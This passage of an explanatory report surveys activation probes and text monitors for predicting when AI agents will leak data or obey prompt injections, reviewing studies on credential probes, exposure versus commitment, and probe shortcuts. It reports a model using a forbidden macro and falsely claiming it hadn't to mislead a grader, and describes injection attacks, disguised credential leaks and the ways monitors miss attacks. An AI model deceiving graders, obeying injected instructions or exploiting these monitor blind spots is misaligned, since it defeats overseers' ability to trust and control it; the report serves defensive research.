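Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is the constant. A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, and larger totals bring the score closer to 1.

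Suppose a model had only three numbers in each list, and training had produced the weights 1.5, −0.5 and 1.0 and the constant −2.0. Just before the agent writes its next step with the customer records, its activations are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5:

(1.5 × 2.0) + (−0.5 × −1.0) + (1.0 × 0.5) − 2.0 = 2.0, and σ(2.0) ≈ 0.88

In another run the activations at the same point are 0.4, 1.0 and 0.9:

(1.5 × 0.4) + (−0.5 × 1.0) + (1.0 × 0.9) − 2.0 = −1.0, and σ(−1.0) ≈ 0.27

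With a threshold of 0.5, the probe raises an alarm in the first run only.

The weights come from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from cases marked bad and cases marked harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. The penalty is −ln(score) for a bad case and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.88 gives a penalty of about 0.13 if the case was bad but about 2.1 if it was harmless, so confident mistakes change the weights the most. Training takes very little computing power because the model itself doesn't change.

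A score of 0.88 means only that the activations resemble the bad training examples more than the harmless ones. Like a reasoning monitor's score, it is not a measured frequency. Because McKenzie and colleagues found their scores poorly calibrated, they picked out uncertain cases by taking those nearest the median score instead of those nearest 0.5.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the weighted sum measures how far the activations lie along it. A linear probe can therefore detect only properties that the model represents roughly as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent many concepts this way. It has considerable experimental support, but it may not hold for a property as specific as "considering an upload that the company has not approved". Also, no choice of weights can recover a contract that was never in the model's input.

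A probe also learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. If every bad example mentioned a password and no harmless one did, the probe could separate them almost perfectly by using the direction for passwords.

### The credential probe

The closest published test to exfiltration is the credential probe that Chauhan and Revankar described in June 2026. Credentials are strings that grant access, such as passwords and the keys programs use to log in to online services. An agent's prompt may contain them alongside web pages or emails that an attacker has written. The probe is meant to detect, before the model produces any output, that the model is about to reveal a credential.

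In models of this type, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a credential's own activations can't reveal what the model is about to do with it. For example, an account number in the 12th customer record has the same activations whether or not an attacker has hidden an instruction in the 1,900th complaint, which comes later.

Chauhan and Revankar therefore read the activations after both the credential and the request, where they can reflect how the two combine. They average the activations at two positions, the final token of the prompt and the point where the model is about to choose its first word. They do this in roughly the last quarter of the layers, which is eight layers in the version they describe in detail.

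Their method then departs from the simple linear probe. It first measures how unusual the activations are compared with those from 500 harmless prompts. For each number in the list, the researchers calculate the average across the harmless prompts and the typical spread around it. They then combine the deviations into one distance per layer:

distance = √[((z₁ − μ₁)/s₁)² + … + ((zₙ − μₙ)/sₙ)²]

Here z is the new reading, μ is the harmless average and s is the spread. Suppose the harmless averages are 1.0, 0.0 and 2.0, with spreads of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and a new prompt gives readings of 2.0, 1.0 and 2.4. These readings are two, one and two spreads from their averages, so the distance is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Dividing by the spread matters because a shift of 0.4 is large for the third reading but small for the second.

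A fuller version of this measure would also account for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. Chauhan and Revankar tried it and got unstable results, because 500 prompts are too few to estimate the relationships among thousands of numbers.

Finally, a small neural network with 9,473 adjustable values, trained on prompts labelled harmless or credential-seeking, turns the eight distances into one alarm score. Unlike a linear probe, the network can learn combinations, such as a large distance in one layer mattering only when another layer also deviates. But it receives only the sizes of the deviations, not their directions. A harmless request unlike the 500 baseline prompts could produce distances similar to those of a credential-seeking prompt and raise an alarm, so the baseline needs to cover the agent's ordinary work.

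### What the credential probe achieved, and where

In tests on Qwen-2.5 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. Chauhan and Revankar compared it with four detectors that read the model's finished output.

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate text match | 0.80 | 11% |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 0.85 | 18% |
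| Activation probe | 0.998 | 1.5% |

They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, some of which contained legitimate requests to use tools, so the 1.5% rate means about 15 false alarms. They also tested disguised leaks, in which the attacker asks for the credential backwards, in fragments or in an encoding such as Base64, which turns data into an unreadable string of letters and digits. Several of these disguises weakened the text detectors, but the probe still worked, even though its training included none of them, because it reads the activations before the model writes the credential in any form.

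The probe did less well on a mixture of attacks from public prompt-injection benchmarks. On its own, it caught 88% of them at the same 1.5% false-alarm rate and added about one millisecond of delay. On the set behind the 0.998, its detection rate must have been at least 98%, because its reported F1 score (a combination of detection rate and alarm precision) was 0.990. The benchmark result is probably a better guide to performance on attacks that the researchers didn't arrange themselves. Their full prototype, which also plants fake credentials and keeps a running leakage budget, caught 94% with a 1.8% false-alarm rate.

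The experiments took place under laboratory conditions that favoured the probe. The researchers knew where each credential was and chose reading positions that came after the request. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable agents in use. Nobody has tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Chauhan and Revankar say that values this high call for careful checks that no test information leaked into training, and that independent replication would need public data and code.

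The most serious gap is in tool calls, where an agent fills in structured fields called arguments, such as a web address and the contents of a file. Chauhan and Revankar did not cover credentials passed through these arguments, and they call this a severe blind spot because many real agents use credentials mainly in tool calls. The customer-records upload would be this kind of leak, since the file would leave in an argument to the upload tool and the agent's visible reply might contain nothing private.

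The experiment also provides little evidence about detecting vague intent. Its bad cases were prompts from someone trying to extract a credential, which is a fairly well-defined target. When an agent considers whether an online formatter could process a file of ordinary business data, its prompt contains no attacker's request. A probe for that situation would need examples of agents considering improper transfers, and someone would have to decide how to label cases where the agent considered one but then chose a local script.

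### Probes for stakes, misalignment and privacy

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, where a model's actions or answers could have substantial real-world consequences. Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, trained probes to detect 18 "misalignment indicators", smaller mental steps that could add up to behaviour such as strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). *NeuroFilter* uses probes to look for attempts to obtain private information that the person asking has no right to.

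| Probe | Training examples | Results on unfamiliar data | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Conversations that GPT-4o wrote, half from high-stakes situations and half from low-stakes ones | Average AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets | About a millionth of the computing cost of a language-model monitor of similar accuracy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Automatically generated conversations of several turns, covering 18 indicators | AUROC 0.935, level with a strong language-model judge | Linear probes on activations that the model has already computed |
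| *NeuroFilter* | 40 conversations of 20 turns in each setting, some harmless and some manipulative | Caught two other styles of attack within five turns | 0.063 milliseconds and 40 KiB of memory per turn |

The high-stakes probe had an impressive AUROC, but with false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They see the probe as a low-compute first filter that passes doubtful cases to a better monitor.

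Even these figures come from fairly clear-cut cases. For both the training and test sets, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, then discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o was unsure. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes ambiguous cases, such as a sentence about a possible online formatter. Performance was also lower on datasets where human labellers disagreed more.

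Particular words or unrelated text could mislead the probe. It flagged a question about using emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, then stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". A request for advice on "responsible money laundering" could get through because it sounded ethical, and a request for help harassing strangers scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. The researchers had tried to prevent such errors by removing training examples that depended too much on single words, so the errors are evidently hard to eliminate. Adding as few as 32 examples from the probe's intended setting noticeably improved its accuracy.

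Even a perfect version of this probe would not detect exfiltration. A file of 2,000 customers' account numbers is high-stakes from the moment the agent opens it, so the probe might reasonably score the whole job as high-stakes, including the parts where the agent counts complaints and adjusts column widths. That score could help an operator decide which jobs to monitor closely, but it would not distinguish the run with an improper upload from the run without one.

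Zhou and colleagues' indicators are closer to the reasoning that comes before an act. Breaking misalignment into smaller steps is appealing because a step such as planning to hide something from the user could appear in several kinds of misbehaviour, so a probe for it might work on a kind that was missing from its training. The researchers tested their probes on five misaligned behaviours, using established benchmarks and conversations designed to elicit bad behaviour, and found few false alarms on natural harmless conversations. These probes would probably be most useful for an agent that knowingly oversteps, and less useful for well-meant shortcuts like the ones Glow found.

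A probe can also be used while a model is still reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether a simple linear probe on the activations of the chain of thought could predict an unsafe final answer. On a sample of 60 cases, the probe did better than both human readers and GPT models given the text. Text classifiers trained for the task did poorly, with F1 scores of around 50 out of 100, largely because harmful-looking reasoning often led to a safe answer. An agent that considers an upload and then rejects it creates the same difficulty. The probe's accuracy did not fall as the reasoning got longer. However, its F1 scores ranged from about 53 to 73 in one set of tests, so activations predicted the outcome better than the text did, but not reliably.

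### Tracking drift across a conversation

A single reading can miss an attack that builds up over many turns. Someone might ask an insurance agent's assistant about appointment times, then the type of clinic, then the length of treatment, and so work out a diagnosis without ever asking for it. *NeuroFilter* deals with this by measuring how the activations change from turn to turn, which it calls activation velocity:

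velocity at turn t = activations after turn t − activations after turn t − 1

A linear probe trained on these changes learns weights that distinguish manipulative conversations from harmless ones. The monitor applies the weights to the velocity at each turn and adds the results to a running total, called cumulative drift. If three turns contribute 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the total is 1.5. With a threshold of 1.2, the monitor raises an alarm at the third turn, although no single turn exceeds the threshold.

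Each velocity is the difference between two neighbouring readings, so when the monitor adds up the velocities, the intermediate readings cancel. The total drift depends only on the first and latest readings. A conversation that moves towards a private topic and then away again can therefore end with a drift near zero. This is useful if the person really did drop the subject, but the operator would need to keep the score from each turn to see that the conversation had moved towards it.

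The tests used invented profiles in an insurance setting and a scheduling setting. In the insurance setting, the monitor detected every manipulative conversation within three turns, with few false alarms. The researchers then ran live attacks of kinds missing from the training data. The threshold tuned on the training conversations had fitted the training attacks too closely, so full detection took up to seven turns for two of these new attack styles. Setting the threshold to zero reduced this to five turns but made a false alarm on one harmless conversation last longer.

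In a harder benchmark, each attack splits a forbidden request into individually harmless questions. The monitor classified more than 80% of conversations correctly after three turns, and its best accuracy was over 90%.

*NeuroFilter* also tested probes on single prompts, where accuracy was close to 100%. The insurance test had 16,000 examples, made by pairing each of 80 distinct prompts with 200 customer profiles. No identical pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles. This makes the accuracy figure less informative, because a probe could do well partly by recognising wording from its training data.

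Probes transferred poorly between settings. The direction for privacy violations in the insurance setting was almost at right angles to the one for scheduling in every layer of the same model, so a score along one is almost no help in predicting a score along the other. A probe for general harmfulness did no better than 65% on the insurance prompts, where guessing would get 50%. A company that trained a probe on attempts to extract medical details should therefore not expect it to protect customer complaints. Fine-tuning the model also weakened many of the probes, so the company would have to retrain them after each update.

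Combining existing probes may be an easier way to cover new settings. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a separate probe for each sensitive attribute, then combined the probes for the attributes that were forbidden in the insurance setting. The combination was over 93.5% accurate in most later layers. A company could in principle keep one probe for phone numbers and another for account numbers, and combine them as each job required. Someone would still have to specify which attributes each recipient must not receive.

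The finding that a probe adds little computing time is the most secure of these, because the model has already computed the activations and the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications. In the same tests, Llama Guard added about 380 milliseconds per turn, and a system of language-model firewalls added 2.8 seconds. A probe can therefore run on every step of every job. However, it can't raise an alarm until the large model has processed the prompt, so *NeuroFilter* took slightly longer to stop an attack than Llama Guard, a smaller model that runs separately.

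In *NeuroFilter*, "intent" means the intent of the person writing to the agent. The paper labels a conversation as bad if that person seeks information improperly, even if the agent would have refused. This makes sense for a filter on incoming requests, but it would not help with the agent that thinks of the formatter by itself, because everyone who wrote to that agent may have made proper requests.

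### Turning activations into readable text

Each probe tests for one thing, which someone has to choose in advance. An operator who hadn't thought of formatting websites might not have a probe that responds to them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that doesn't require this choice. It translates a list of activations into a few short passages of English. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a way around the hard-to-interpret output of earlier tools.

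The method uses two language models, both of which begin as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single list of activations, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original list. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals:

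error = average of (original activations − reconstructed activations)²

The idea is that the reconstructor can recover the activations only from a description that carries real information about them. In the published versions, the reconstruction accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average and 100% means a perfect copy.

Descriptions of a model's activations can reveal things that the model never writes. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task and told it not to use macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. Its written output included no reasoning about this, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and characterized the added line as a way to mislead that grader. An agent that had decided to make an improper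 upload without writing about it might leave similar traces.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, the word the model then used for the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something the model was using.

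The same descriptions contain statements that are plainly false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description cited a specific source that the passage didn't mention. This is unsurprising because training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations and doesn't check whether the sentences are true. The reconstructor can recover much of the activations from a description that gets the general subject right, so an invented title on the same subject may do little harm to the result. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can produce plausible details that the activations don't contain. A linear probe has less capacity to do this because it outputs only a number, though that number can be wrong.

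In tests, deleting a true statement from a description generally made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not reduce it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names, quotations and other details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. If the descriptions of ten consecutive tokens in the customer-records job mentioned sending data outside, that would be a good reason to read the transcript, but a particular website named in one of them could easily be invented.

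Reading ten consecutive tokens takes a lot of computation because each description is about 500 tokens long. Translating a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating around five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. The method is better suited to examining a few moments that another monitor has flagged than to monitoring every step.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, gives an example of a verbaliser wrongly describing an agent's activations. The main experiment compares ways of predicting an agent's unsafe tool calls, including descriptions from a verbaliser that other researchers had released for Qwen-2.5 7B. Sinha took the activations from layer 20 of 28, at the last token before each decision. In one task, a user asked for the date and time of their next yoga class, and the agent only had to look at a calendar, which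 nobody had tampered with in this run. The description referred to "a workflow pattern about a savings balance check", although the task involved no savings balance.

In two other runs of the yoga task, an attacker had hidden an instruction in the calendar. The agent sent an unauthorised email in one run and deleted a file in the other. The descriptions Sinha quotes from those runs are mostly about structured text formats and numbered steps, and a keyword check classed them as harmless. A monitor that searched descriptions for financial data could have raised an alarm over the run with nothing wrong and passed both runs that ended in an unsafe action. Sinha used a small model and generated only one short description per reading, so descriptions from a larger model, compared across several tokens, might have worked better.

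## Whether an alarm detects the situation or the coming action

An agent that reads a hidden instruction is in a dangerous situation whether or not it obeys. Exposure means the agent has suspicious or hostile content in front of it, and commitment means it goes on to take the unsafe action. In the customer-records example, the agent is exposed in every run where it reads a complaint with a planted instruction, but it commits only in the runs where it then uploads the file.

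An operator deciding whether to stop a job mostly wants to know whether the agent has committed to acting on a malicious instruction. Testing whether the agent has encountered the instruction is much easier, because the researchers planted it and know exactly where it is.

### How a monitor can score well without predicting the action

Many tests compare attacked runs with clean ones, so they count an alarm as correct on any attacked run, even one where the agent ignored the attack and finished its work. Labelling runs by what the agent did is better, but it can still mislead if most of the harmless runs are clean.

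Suppose a monitor detects planted instructions perfectly but has no information about whether the agent will obey them. A tester tries it on 100 runs in which the agent uploaded the file, 100 in which the agent read the instruction and ignored it, and 400 with no instruction at all. The monitor ranks every unsafe run above every clean run, but it can only guess between the unsafe runs and the ones where the agent ignored the instruction:

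AUROC = (400 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.90

This looks like good evidence that the monitor can foresee an upload. With more clean runs it would look even better.

### Sinha's 280 cases

Sinha, who also ran the yoga-class tests, designed an experiment to separate an agent's exposure to an attack from its commitment to an unsafe action. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates several applications, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker tasks. The main set of cases comes from a simulated office workspace with email, a calendar and files. Pairing 40 user tasks with six attacker tasks gave 240 attacked cases, and running the same 40 tasks without an attack gave the clean cases. The agent, Qwen-2.5 7B, chose its own tool calls. It acted unsafely in 141 of the attacked cases and safely in the other 99.

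Each case had three steps, with the tool call at the third, so a monitor could give at most two steps' warning. Sinha trained the first probe in the usual way, with the unsafe cases in one group and everything else in the other. The probe averaged the activations in each group and scored new activations by which average was closer. Sinha tested it on cases held back from training.

| What happened | Cases | Flagged before the action |
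|---|---|---|
| Attacked, agent acted unsafely | 141 | 141 |
| Attacked, agent stayed safe | 99 | 99 |
| No attack | 40 | 18 |

Of the 280 cases, 141 (50.4%) were unsafe. The alarm flagged 258 cases, including all 141 unsafe ones, so 54.7% of flagged cases were unsafe, about four percentage points above the overall rate. It flagged all 240 attacked cases, so it could not distinguish the unsafe ones among them from the safe ones. The absence of an alarm was more informative, since all 22 unflagged cases were clean.

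The probe detected exposure to an attack better than it predicted unsafe actions. It ranked every attacked-but-safe case above every clean one, for an AUROC of 1.000. Its AUROC was 0.672 for ranking unsafe cases above attacked-but-safe ones using only the two steps before the action.

A classifier trained on the verbaliser's descriptions had an even wider gap. Its overall AUROC was 0.950 when the step at which the agent acted was included, but its AUROC on the earlier steps of attacked cases was 0.556, which is hardly better than guessing.

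### Retraining on attacked cases only

The activations did contain information about commitment, but the choice of training examples had kept the probe from using it. Sinha retrained on the 240 attacked cases alone to distinguish unsafe cases from safe ones, using only activations from before the action. Every example now contained an injection, so detecting one no longer helped. The simple probe improved from 0.672 to 0.763, and a linear probe, which Sinha calls the logistic probe, reached 0.853.

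That is a real recovery, but on this task an operator could have achieved nearly all of it without access to the model's activations. A text classifier that scored words and two-word phrases in the prompt reached 0.855. When cases from the same user task were kept on the same side of the train-test split, the logistic probe reached 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780.

The model's own forecast was much worse. Sinha gave Qwen the same context and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to comply with the injected instruction. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.615, while its ratings of whether there was an injection had an AUROC of 0.985. A small model that recognises an attack may therefore still predict its own actions poorly, so an operator shouldn't skip checking the action because the model gave a low rating. A more capable model might forecast better, but the experiment did not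 test one.

Sinha also checked whether the probe had merely learned which attacker goals tend to succeed. With each of the six goals held out in turn, the probe reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.95, while a predictor using only the goal could reach at most 0.63.

An AUROC of 0.853 still leaves many false alarms. To catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the logistic probe had to flag 34% of the attacked-but-safe ones. On these 240 cases, an alarm at that threshold would be correct about 79% of the time, compared with 59% for assuming that every attacked agent will comply. This is far more useful than the first probe's alarm, but blocking on it would stop about a third of the agents that were ignoring the attack.

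The result may help explain why researchers disagree about such probes. Sinha cites work by Fomin and colleagues in which a probe separated constructed examples perfectly but did not fire in any of 342 cases where the model then acted unsafely. Training on the wrong comparison could produce a failure like this, although Sinha did not rerun their data.

### Other models and unfamiliar attacks

Sinha repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with 480 attacked cases for each model. Mistral acted unsafely in 167 of them and OLMo-2 in 201. The table gives AUROCs, with the commitment columns computed only from the steps before the action in attacked cases.

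| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: commitment | Attacked cases only: commitment | Text classifier: commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

Training on attacked cases worked for all three models, while the usual training gave a different result each time. Mistral's 0.282 for exposure is well below 0.5, so the probe tended to score clean cases higher than attacked-but-safe ones. One likely reason is that 313 of its 353 harmless training cases were attacked, so the probe learned to give attacked-but-safe cases low scores. That can't fully explain the result, because OLMo-2 had a similar mix (279 of 319) and its probe tended to score attacked-but-safe cases higher than clean ones. An operator can't assume that a probe with the usual training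 detects either exposure or commitment without testing it for both.

The retrained monitors were less reliable on unfamiliar material. Sinha tested the Qwen monitors from the workspace tasks on four other attack wordings and on a travel-booking application.

| Monitor | Workspace | New attack wordings | Travel booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.763 | 0.756 | 0.837 |
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.572 | 0.684 |
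| Text classifier | 0.855 | 0.794 | 0.717 |
| Model's own forecast | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.641 |

The logistic probe was the best probe on familiar tasks but lost most of its advantage elsewhere. The simple probe's performance fell less, but that comparison rests on only 33 unsafe cases among the new wordings and 15 in travel, and Sinha chose the simple probe as the main monitor after seeing these results. When both sets were pooled, the simple probe and the text classifier both scored 0.72.

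The results have other limits. All three models are small, and all the cases come from one benchmark. The agent chose an action from a prepared situation rather than working through a live task. Qwen never acted unsafely in the banking and Slack applications, so there were no unsafe actions to predict there. No attacker tried to evade the monitors. The retrained monitors were trained only on attacked cases, and their false-alarm rate on ordinary clean work is unknown. They would have to run behind another monitor that first detected the injection.

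### Why the tool rule scored perfectly

In Sinha's comparison, a rule that checked the agent's proposed tool call against a list of unsafe tools had an AUROC of 1.000 for unsafe actions. The experiment labelled a case unsafe if the first tool call named a tool from the set associated with the attacker's task. The rule and the label checked the same fact, so the score was perfect by definition.

The rule could still be useful, because a system can check a call after the model writes it and before anything runs. But the rule gives no warning before the model writes the call, and its score is no evidence about leaks that a tool's name doesn't reveal. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a summary to a manager, and an injected instruction changes only the recipient. The agent still calls the correct tool, so the rule would miss the leak. Sinha leaves this kind of hijack for later work. The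 rule would also miss an upload to an unapproved formatting service if the upload tool was allowed.

In the experiment, "commitment" therefore means choosing a tool that the attacker wanted the agent to use. That choice overlaps with exfiltration, but a monitor that predicts the choice may not predict who will receive the data.

### What exposure probes detect

The largest study of exposure, *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers much bigger models. The researchers trained linear probes on eight open-weight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injected attack, regardless of what the agent did next. In their hardest test, the application, the attack wording and the agent's instructions were all absent from the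 training data, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These values are slightly optimistic because the researchers reported the layer that scored best on that same test, but the signal was clearly strong.

The signal also carried over to other material. A probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and one trained in English reached 0.940 on a Chinese version of the tasks. When Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until the agent obeyed them, the Qwen3-8B probe still detected exposure in the agent's activations, at 0.999.

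The probe on Qwen3-8B also worked on transcripts of other models' runs, where it did about as well as probes on those models themselves. This could help a company that rents a closed model, because it could run a small open model over the transcripts. The result also helps show what the probe measures, since Qwen3-8B took no part in the other agents' decisions and its activations could reflect only what was in the transcripts.

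How well an exposure alarm predicts the coming action depends on how often the agent carries out the attack after being exposed to it. Qwen3-8B did so in 24.1% of the runs where an injection reached it. GLM-5.2, a much larger model, did so in 0.4% of 39,800 such runs. A perfect exposure detector would have raised an alarm in all 39,800, but GLM-5.2 carried out the attack in only about 160 of them.

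Dong and colleagues then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B was exposed and the probe had correctly detected the exposure. Another language model judged the reasoning and tool call for each turn. In 47.0% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk but did not respond to it properly. In 30.9% it never discussed the risk, and in 22.1% it reasoned defensively and acted safely. An agent that doesn't mention an attack may still ignore it, so the first two shares can't be added together to give a rate of unsafe actions. When the agent reasoned and acted defensively, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but such turns accounted for fewer than half of the failed attacks.

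The same study trained a probe to predict whether the attack would succeed. On Qwen3-8B its AUROC was between 0.825 and 0.891, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. The success test also included turns with no injection in the latest result, so even its lower values may owe something to exposure. (The researchers use their exposure probe to trigger a written reminder to the agent, which does not require knowing whether the agent would have complied.)

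### When the probe has learned something simpler

A high score for exposure doesn't guarantee that a probe has detected an attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, rebuilt Dong and colleagues' kind of probe for six open models. They also trained a classifier without activations, using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the text, and it reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool result longer, so a classifier can find most of them from position and length alone.

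Kale and Vishwanath then removed the injections or replaced them with harmless material at the same point in the same task. In applications the probes had been trained on, the usual kind of probe flagged a median of 80% of cases with the injection removed. It flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack, and 90% of ordinary requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. A file of 2,000 complaints contains many such requests, so a line like "Please call me before Friday" could set off an alarm without any attack.

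Adding matched harmless examples to the training data greatly reduced false alarms. The new probes, which also used a slightly different classifier, flagged 17% of the cases with the injection removed, 11% of the formatted notices and 33% of the ordinary requests. With the threshold set on normal traffic, they still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probes flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text.

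Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, propose a protocol for catching such shortcuts. Their probe monitored an agent that reads screenshots and detected malicious banners on web pages with an AUROC of 0.998. (The credential probe's identical AUROC comes from an unrelated study.) They changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour, then measured how well the probe ranked the malicious banner above each substitute.

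| Substitute for the malicious banner | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A coloured rectangle with no text | 0.990 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.718 |
| Scrambled characters | 0.489 |

The probe distinguished a malicious banner from a blank one but not from one containing gibberish. Its apparent success may have come mostly from detecting text on the banner.

Under the protocol, researchers first report how well simple features such as length and position separate the cases. They then compare the attack with harmless material that looks the same. They estimate uncertainty by resampling whole runs, because the steps within a run are not independent. Finally, they limit their claims to what these checks support. Li and colleagues would let a researcher say that a probe distinguishes clean pages from this kind of attack in this dataset, but not that it "detects malicious content" if it can't rank the attack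 above scrambled text.

The protocol used one model, 20 test runs and five harmless instructions. The 95% interval for scrambled text runs from 0.327 to 0.647, so the true value could be moderately above or below chance. The checks test only for exposure, so a probe could pass them all and still give the same score to an agent that obeys and one that refuses.

### Needing a tool without an attacker

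An attack usually asks the agent to use a tool, so a probe might respond to the coming tool call rather than to the attack. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, show that activations contain information that makes this mistake possible. They gave six models arithmetic, factual and procedural tasks with no attacker present. If a model failed a task without tools, they labelled the tool as necessary. A linear probe predicted this label from the activations before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. It also worked within each difficulty level, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

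The agent with the broken table also needs a tool. Its activations might contain a strong signal that it can't finish the table unaided, and that signal would be the same whether it then used a local script or an outside website. A probe trained on attacked runs with many extra tool calls and clean runs with fewer could flag this need as a coming leak. Including clean runs that require the same tools would help rule that out.

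Needing a tool does not mean the agent will call one, either. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared whether four models needed a tool with whether they called it. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the models called an unnecessary tool or skipped a necessary one in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. Probes could often detect both the need for a tool and the coming call. But in the later layers, at the last token before the answer, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so a score for need would be almost useless for predicting the call.

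### Signals closer to the action

Some ways of reading a model may track its behaviour better than others. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods on two models, scoring successful and failed attacks separately against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. On a Qwen model, a probe trained to detect injections had an AUROC of 0.898 for failed attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction scored 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. The pattern was the same on the second model.

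The injection probe would give an operator its clearest alarms when the agent was resisting. The attention method looks more promising, but Gupta and Tembey, unlike Sinha, did not rank successful attacks directly against unsuccessful ones. They also judged success by the model's written response, not by a tool call.

The layer a probe reads may also matter. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that a probe could detect an attack in every layer of Qwen3-4B with at least 80% accuracy. They then took runs in which the model complied with the attack and replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it resisted. This made little difference in the first 18 of the 36 layers, but in later layers it made the model resist in 80% to 90% of cases. A probe on the early layers could therefore detect the attack even though replacing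 the activations there had little effect on whether the model complied.

Across five models, the effect peaked between 63% and 91% of the way through the layers. Sinha's probe on Qwen read a layer 71% of the way through, which is a plausible place to look. But these attacks were in the user's own message. For instructions hidden in retrieved content, the replacement worked in at most 43.3% of cases in the main test, and random numbers of the same overall size worked just as often. There is not yet good evidence that the same layers control whether an agent obeys instructions in a web page or an email.

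### What a pre-action alarm supports

What an operator can fairly conclude from an alarm depends on which harmless cases the monitor had to tell apart from the bad ones.

| Harmless cases in the test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
| Clean runs | The monitor separates these attacked runs from clean ones, perhaps by length or position |
| Matched runs with harmless text in place of the attack | The monitor responds to the attacker's request itself |
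| Attacked runs in which the agent stayed safe | The monitor predicts which attacked agents will comply, for this model and these kinds of task |

Most published alarms support a conclusion such as "this agent has probably read an injected instruction", which is a good reason to examine the agent's next tool call. Concluding that the agent is about to send the data out requires the comparison in the last row. Sinha's results show that a monitor can do well enough on that comparison to be useful, but that its performance can fall sharply when the attack or the application changes.

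No experiment here includes an agent that thinks of an improper transfer by itself. A proper test would compare runs in which the customer-records agent considered an online formatter and then uploaded the file with runs in which it considered one but then used a local script. All of these runs would contain the same vague sentence, so a monitor could not score well just by detecting it. Without such a test, an alarm at that sentence shows only that the agent has raised the possibility.

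## How likely an alarm is to be right

Even if a monitor did predict the agent's next action, most of its alarms could be false. Harmless actions vastly outnumber attempts to leak data, so flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false alarms than there are real attempts.

### From error rates to alarm precision

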